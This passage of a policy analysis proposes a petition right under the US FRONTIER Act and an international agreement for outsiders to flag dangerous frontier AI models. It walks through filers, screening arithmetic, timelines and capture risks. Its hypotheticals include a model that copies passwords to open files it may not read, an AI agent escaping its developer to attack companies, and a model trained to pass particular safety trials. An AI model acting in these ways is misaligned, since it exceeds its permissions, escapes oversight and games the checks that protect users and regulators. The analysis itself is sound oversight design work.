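The bill also drops protection against retaliation for employees, the people most likely to have evidence. The June draft included this protection, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that an employee could use the new reporting channel but might lose their job for it.

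### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless the outgoing Congress passes it, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Her version would expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she published an outline on November 19 but not the full text. Press accounts of the outline do not mention a petition right.

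The outline would also keep state laws in force where they protect the public more than the federal law does. As introduced, the bill stops states from imposing new obligations on developers over risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of that restriction. Under the outline, a state could give its residents a right to petition its own regulator, and that regulator would still have some rules to enforce.

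Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits. He is also promoting the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. That Act would be a poor place to put a petition right. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, expressly covers internal use.

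Any bill still needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* predicts that the threat of a veto will block heavy regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees openings for bipartisan legislation and notes that the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. But it says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

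Because of the elections, a petition right is easier to put into a House bill than to enact before the next presidential election. Supporters might do best to attach it to a bill the President would be reluctant to veto. In November, lawmakers were trying to do this by attaching limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

### A domestic version, part by part

Anyone could still report an incident, but only four kinds of filer would have a right to a decision:

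| Filer | Condition | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Disclose any commercial interest in the outcome | The regulator can continue the case if the filer withdraws |
| Downstream providers | Use the model in a real product | The developer may not cut off access in retaliation |
| Designated groups | Meet criteria written into the law | A body independent of the regulator chooses them |
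| Scientific experts | Any three members of an official panel | They may not take part in testing the model afterwards |

The idea of designated groups comes from British super-complaints. The three-member rule is looser than the EU's, which lets only the scientific panel as a whole send an alert.

A developer that was unwilling to slow down alone could also petition the regulator to seek the same testing commitment from every large developer. The regulator would negotiate with each company separately, so the companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves. Congress would still need to state that complying with these commitments does not violate antitrust law.

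The petition would name the developer, explain how the danger could cause serious harm, and include "sufficient, credible evidence", the standard for labour petitions about Mexican factories. The filer would certify the facts, face a penalty for knowingly false statements, and list the evidence the developer probably holds. The filer would not have to prove that the model is dangerous or that anyone broke a rule.

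One reason to set the standard of proof this low is that an outsider's test results could rarely settle whether a model is dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the limits of current safety tests. It cites one researcher's argument that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Other researchers cited in the review want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". In this design, the petitioner has to raise a credible doubt, and the developer then has to answer it with its own evidence.

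Petitions would go to the Under Secretary, but a small panel of outside experts with no financial ties to developers would decide which ones proceed. Without the panel, an administration that disliked a petition could block it at the first step, because the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. Anti-dumping law similarly divides power between the Commerce Department and the independent International Trade Commission.

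The panel would have 10 days to accept a petition or refuse it with reasons, and the regulator would have 45 days from filing to reach a result. If either deadline passed without a decision, the petitioner could go to court immediately, and the developer's verification organisation would have to start an extra assessment. Evidence of an imminent catastrophe would go to the Secretary within 72 hours.

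Once a case was open, the regulator could demand documents, interview employees and test the model, even if the developer used it only internally. It could then accept commitments from the developer, as the European Commission can under Article 93(3) of the AI Act, but with a fixed penalty for breaking them.

The FRONTIER Act already comes close to providing this. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, and a violation can cost up to $1 million a day. If a developer wrote its commitment into its framework, the commitment would become enforceable without any new penalty. However, the bill lets developers change their frameworks if they publish a justification within 30 days. A petition law would have to require developers to get the regulator's consent to change a negotiated term.

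The commitments should cover successor models and say when they end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how governments could decide when to relax limits on AI development, and much of the reasoning applies here. A good condition for ending a commitment is accurate, meaning it is met only when the risk has really fallen, and easy to verify. These aims often conflict. For example, a commitment that ends once the model passes 10,000 trials without misbehaving is easy to check, but the developer might train the model to pass those particular trials.

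The regulator would publish its decision, any commitments, and the petition itself with dangerous details and trade secrets removed. Commitments would take effect at once, and the public would then have four weeks to comment before the regulator confirmed or revised them. Regulators usually invite comments first, but that would leave the model in use without the new safeguards for another month.

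A petitioner could ask a court to review a refusal, and the developer could challenge an order. A campaign group might still lack standing to sue, so the law could let a state attorney general take over its case. The FRONTIER Act already lets attorneys general receive safety reports and sue developers over violations.

### Why the screen matters

Suppose that the regulator receives 100 petitions in a year and that 10 are sound, meaning that a full investigation would confirm the danger. If it investigates them all, nine out of ten investigations find nothing. Now suppose that the expert panel passes 80% of the sound petitions and 10% of the unsound ones:

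sound cases opened: 0.8 × 10 = 8

unsound cases opened: 0.1 × 90 = 9

The regulator opens 17 cases and nearly half of them are sound, although it has also turned away two sound petitions.

The same panel would do much worse if anyone could file. If the regulator received 1,000 petitions and still only 10 were sound, it would investigate 8 sound petitions and 99 unsound ones, so only about one investigation in thirteen would find a real problem. This is the main argument for giving only certain filers a right to a decision, even though that restriction will exclude some people with good evidence.

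A stricter panel might pass 60% of sound petitions and 2% of unsound ones. Out of the original 100 petitions, it would open about eight cases, six of them sound. At $500,000 per investigation, it would save about $4.6 million a year but miss two more sound petitions. It is better only if each missed sound petition costs the public less than about $2.3 million. A model that could kill people or shut down a hospital's computers would often do far more damage than that, so the panel should probably tolerate quite a few unsound cases.

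### An international version

Like the labour mechanism, the international version needs at least two governments to agree on at least one common rule. For instance, they could require developers to test models above a certain size before release and to report any loss of control.

In their review, Scholefield and colleagues describe many proposals for such rules, most of which apply above a fixed amount of training computation. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, and the highest is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. They themselves propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause a model's development. A treaty like this could include a petition right that lets outsiders bring a problem to the institutes' attention.

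The same four kinds of filer would petition their own government, which would have 15 days to check the evidence. If the evidence was credible, the government would have to ask the developer's government for consultations. That government would investigate the developer, and the two governments would negotiate a plan for that company, much as the United States and Mexico do for individual factories. If they could not agree, a panel of technical experts would rule. If the panel ruled against the developer, the petitioners' government could restrict the model in its own market.

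This threat would work best for a large market such as the EU. A small country that blocked a leading model might hurt its own businesses more than the developer, so it would have to act with other countries.

The United States might resist the idea because so many leading developers are American. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Most foreign petitions would probably concern American companies, so American negotiators would have good reason to ask for conditions like those that shield American workplaces from the labour mechanism.

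### The US-China dialogue and Canada's proposed board

Axios reported that in September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. A private petition could lead to a warning through that channel if, for example, it contained evidence that an AI agent had escaped from a Chinese developer and was attacking American companies. Both governments would want to know about such an incident quickly.

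The dialogue would be less useful for consultations about a developer's ordinary safety practices. The two governments have not agreed on a rule for judging them, and each could dismiss a petition from the other country's companies as a commercial attack. An American official might have more success by having government experts confirm the evidence and then presenting it as the government's own concern. But the petitioner would then have no formal role and might never learn what happened.

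Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation after the banking crisis. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister since 2025, chaired the financial board from 2011 to 2018. That board monitors risks, coordinates standards and organises reviews of its members' policies, but its decisions are not legally binding.

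A technology board with similar powers could write the common rule that the international version needs and supply experts whom neither side had appointed, but it could not force a developer or a government to do anything. It could also publish how many petitions each government received and how each government answered them, which the United States does not do for labour petitions. The board would also give a voice to countries without frontier developers, which a dialogue between the United States and China does not.

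### One petition through both versions

A hypothetical company sells accounting software that runs on a frontier model. Its engineers find that when the model works unattended, it sometimes copies passwords and uses them to open files it has no permission to read. The company gives its records to a designated consumer group, which files a petition on January 4, 2028. The developer is American in the domestic version of this example and based in another country that has signed the agreement in the international version.

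| Step | Domestic version | International version |
|---|---|---|
| The group files | January 4 | January 4 |
| Decision to open | January 14: the panel accepts the petition | January 19: the government requests consultations |
| First response | January 25: the developer answers and hands over its test results | January 24: the developer's government agrees to investigate |
| Findings | February 8: outside testers report | February 23: the developer's government reports |
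| Commitments | February 18 | March 9 |
| If the talks fail | February 18: the regulator decides whether to seek an order | April 23: the expert panel rules |

The developer might promise to block the model from using any password a user had not given it, have an outside laboratory test each new version for the same behaviour, and report any repeat within 72 hours. In the domestic version, the public could comment until March 17, and the regulator would confirm or revise the terms by April 3.

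Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that a model's median time in the lead was about seven weeks. If this model took the lead on the day the group filed, it would typically be overtaken around February 22. The domestic commitments would arrive four days before that and the international ones 16 days after. Both estimates are generous, because the company would have spent time collecting evidence before anyone filed.

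Existing procedures are slower. A British regulator has 90 days just to respond to a super-complaint, nearly twice the median lead, and the USTR can take 45 days to decide whether to open a Section 301 case.

A model can still do harm after newer models overtake it. Customers keep using it, and its developer may train the next one the same way. A late commitment is worth little unless it also covers the model's successors. Speed matters most when the petitioner wants to change something before a release.

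The international timetable also has to allow for governments that decide to leave the agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement to limit AI, based partly on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a large data centre. If the developer's government gave notice on January 19, the day it received the request, it would remain bound until about May 19, almost four weeks after the expert panel's ruling. Delays could easily use up that margin, since two panel requests under the labour mechanism had produced no public result after nearly two years.

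### Harassment, capture and overload

A rival could file a petition just before a competitor's launch in the hope of delaying it. To prevent this, a petition would not suspend a release and would stay confidential until the expert panel accepted it. The rival also could not secure a private deal by offering to drop the petition, because the regulator could continue without the petitioner. Some harassment would still occur, and an innocent developer might spend weeks handing over documents. Excluding rivals would probably do more harm, since few other outsiders have the technical knowledge to recognise a dangerous shortcut.

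Capture is harder to prevent and could take two forms. Developers might win over a regulator that depends on them for expertise, or an administration might use its powers against companies it dislikes. The Cato Institute, which worries more about the second risk, wants a clear numerical threshold for government action and says officials should have to go before a judge to defend any attempt to shut down a model.

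The FRONTIER Act meets the first demand fairly well because it defines a catastrophic risk partly by the same numbers as SB 53. It does less to meet the second, because a provisional emergency order can last 45 days, during which a court could normally hear only constitutional claims against it. A petition would at least create a public record of the evidence and the official reasons, making favouritism and retaliation easier to spot.

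Petitions could also guard against capture of the verification organisations, which developers would choose and pay. The bill requires these organisations to be independent of the AI industry and lets the Under Secretary revoke their licences, but it also protects them from almost all lawsuits. If outsiders could petition for a revocation, or for a second assessment by a different organisation, assessors would have more reason to be rigorous.

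The regulator may not have enough staff to do any of this well. If each investigation takes five specialists 45 days, the 17 cases in the screening example would require about 10 full-time specialists over a year, and investigating all 100 petitions would require about 62. Ten is manageable, but petitions would probably arrive in bursts after a major release or accident. Five cases in the same month would require 25 specialists, and AI developers pay very well for their skills.

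Verification organisations could do some of the testing at the developer's expense, but the regulator would still need staff who can understand the results. If Congress would not pay for that expertise, it should create a narrower right with longer deadlines, because a regulator that could not keep up might meet the 10-day limit by refusing nearly every petition.

### Secret evidence

Some of the developer's evidence should stay secret. Publishing a test that shows how a model could help make a pathogen might be dangerous, and a description of a new training method could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. The FRONTIER Act exempts the verification organisations' reports from freedom of information requests. A petitioner might therefore lose its case because of documents it has not seen.

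American anti-dumping cases offer a partial solution. A petitioner's lawyers can read the other side's confidential figures under a protective order, but may not show them to their client. The same rule could let a designated group's lawyers and technical advisers examine a developer's test results. Dangerous material would still have to stay with government experts, who could summarize it.

A petition right could also let petitioners challenge excessive secrecy. Under the bill, state attorneys general who receive the reports can complain that a developer has removed too much from the public version, and the Under Secretary must review the matter within 30 days. Congress could give designated groups the same right to complain. They would still have to trust the regulator about whatever remained hidden, and no arrangement is likely to remove that problem entirely.

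### Foreign policy

Governments dislike having private parties decide when they must confront another country. A petition about a Chinese developer might arrive during negotiations on trade or nuclear weapons. American judges are also reluctant to interfere in foreign policy.

Officials can keep discretion even under a law that seems to leave them none, as a whaling case from the 1980s shows. Congress had required the Secretary of Commerce to certify any country whose fishing undermined the international whaling agreement, and certification would automatically lead to a loss of fishing rights in American waters. In 1984 the Secretary instead accepted a promise from Japan to end commercial whaling by 1988. Conservation groups sued to force a certification and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4 in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986).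 It held that courts could hear the case but that the law allowed the Secretary to accept Japan's promise.

Under the international version, the government would only have to request a conversation, which is much less than imposing a sanction. It could choose the tone and what to offer. The law could also let the President postpone a request for up to 60 days after confidentially telling Congress why. An administration determined to do nothing could still hold a short, pointless meeting, but the petitioner would then have a formal record of the government's inaction, as the AFL-CIO did in 2004.

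### Commitments too weak to matter

A regulator facing a deadline may accept commitments that change very little. Parts of OpenAI's 2025 agreement are open to the same criticism. The domestic version could require the regulator to explain what each commitment adds to the developer's existing practice and why it resolves the danger described in the petition. Public comments would help expose commitments that add little.

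The quality of the offer will depend mostly on what happens if the developer refuses. A developer that earns $20 billion a year from a model would lose about $2.5 billion in revenue if the Secretary suspended the model for 45 days. If the developer sees a 2% chance of that, its expected loss is about $49 million. If the worst it faces is instead a 10% chance of a $1 million daily penalty for 45 days, its expected loss is $4.5 million.

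The Secretary can suspend a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk, and the password problem in the invented petition would probably not qualify. Petitions about serious but smaller dangers would therefore tend to produce modest commitments unless Congress created a penalty stronger than a fine but weaker than a suspension. Congress could, for example, let the regulator stop a developer from adding new customers until it fixed the problem.
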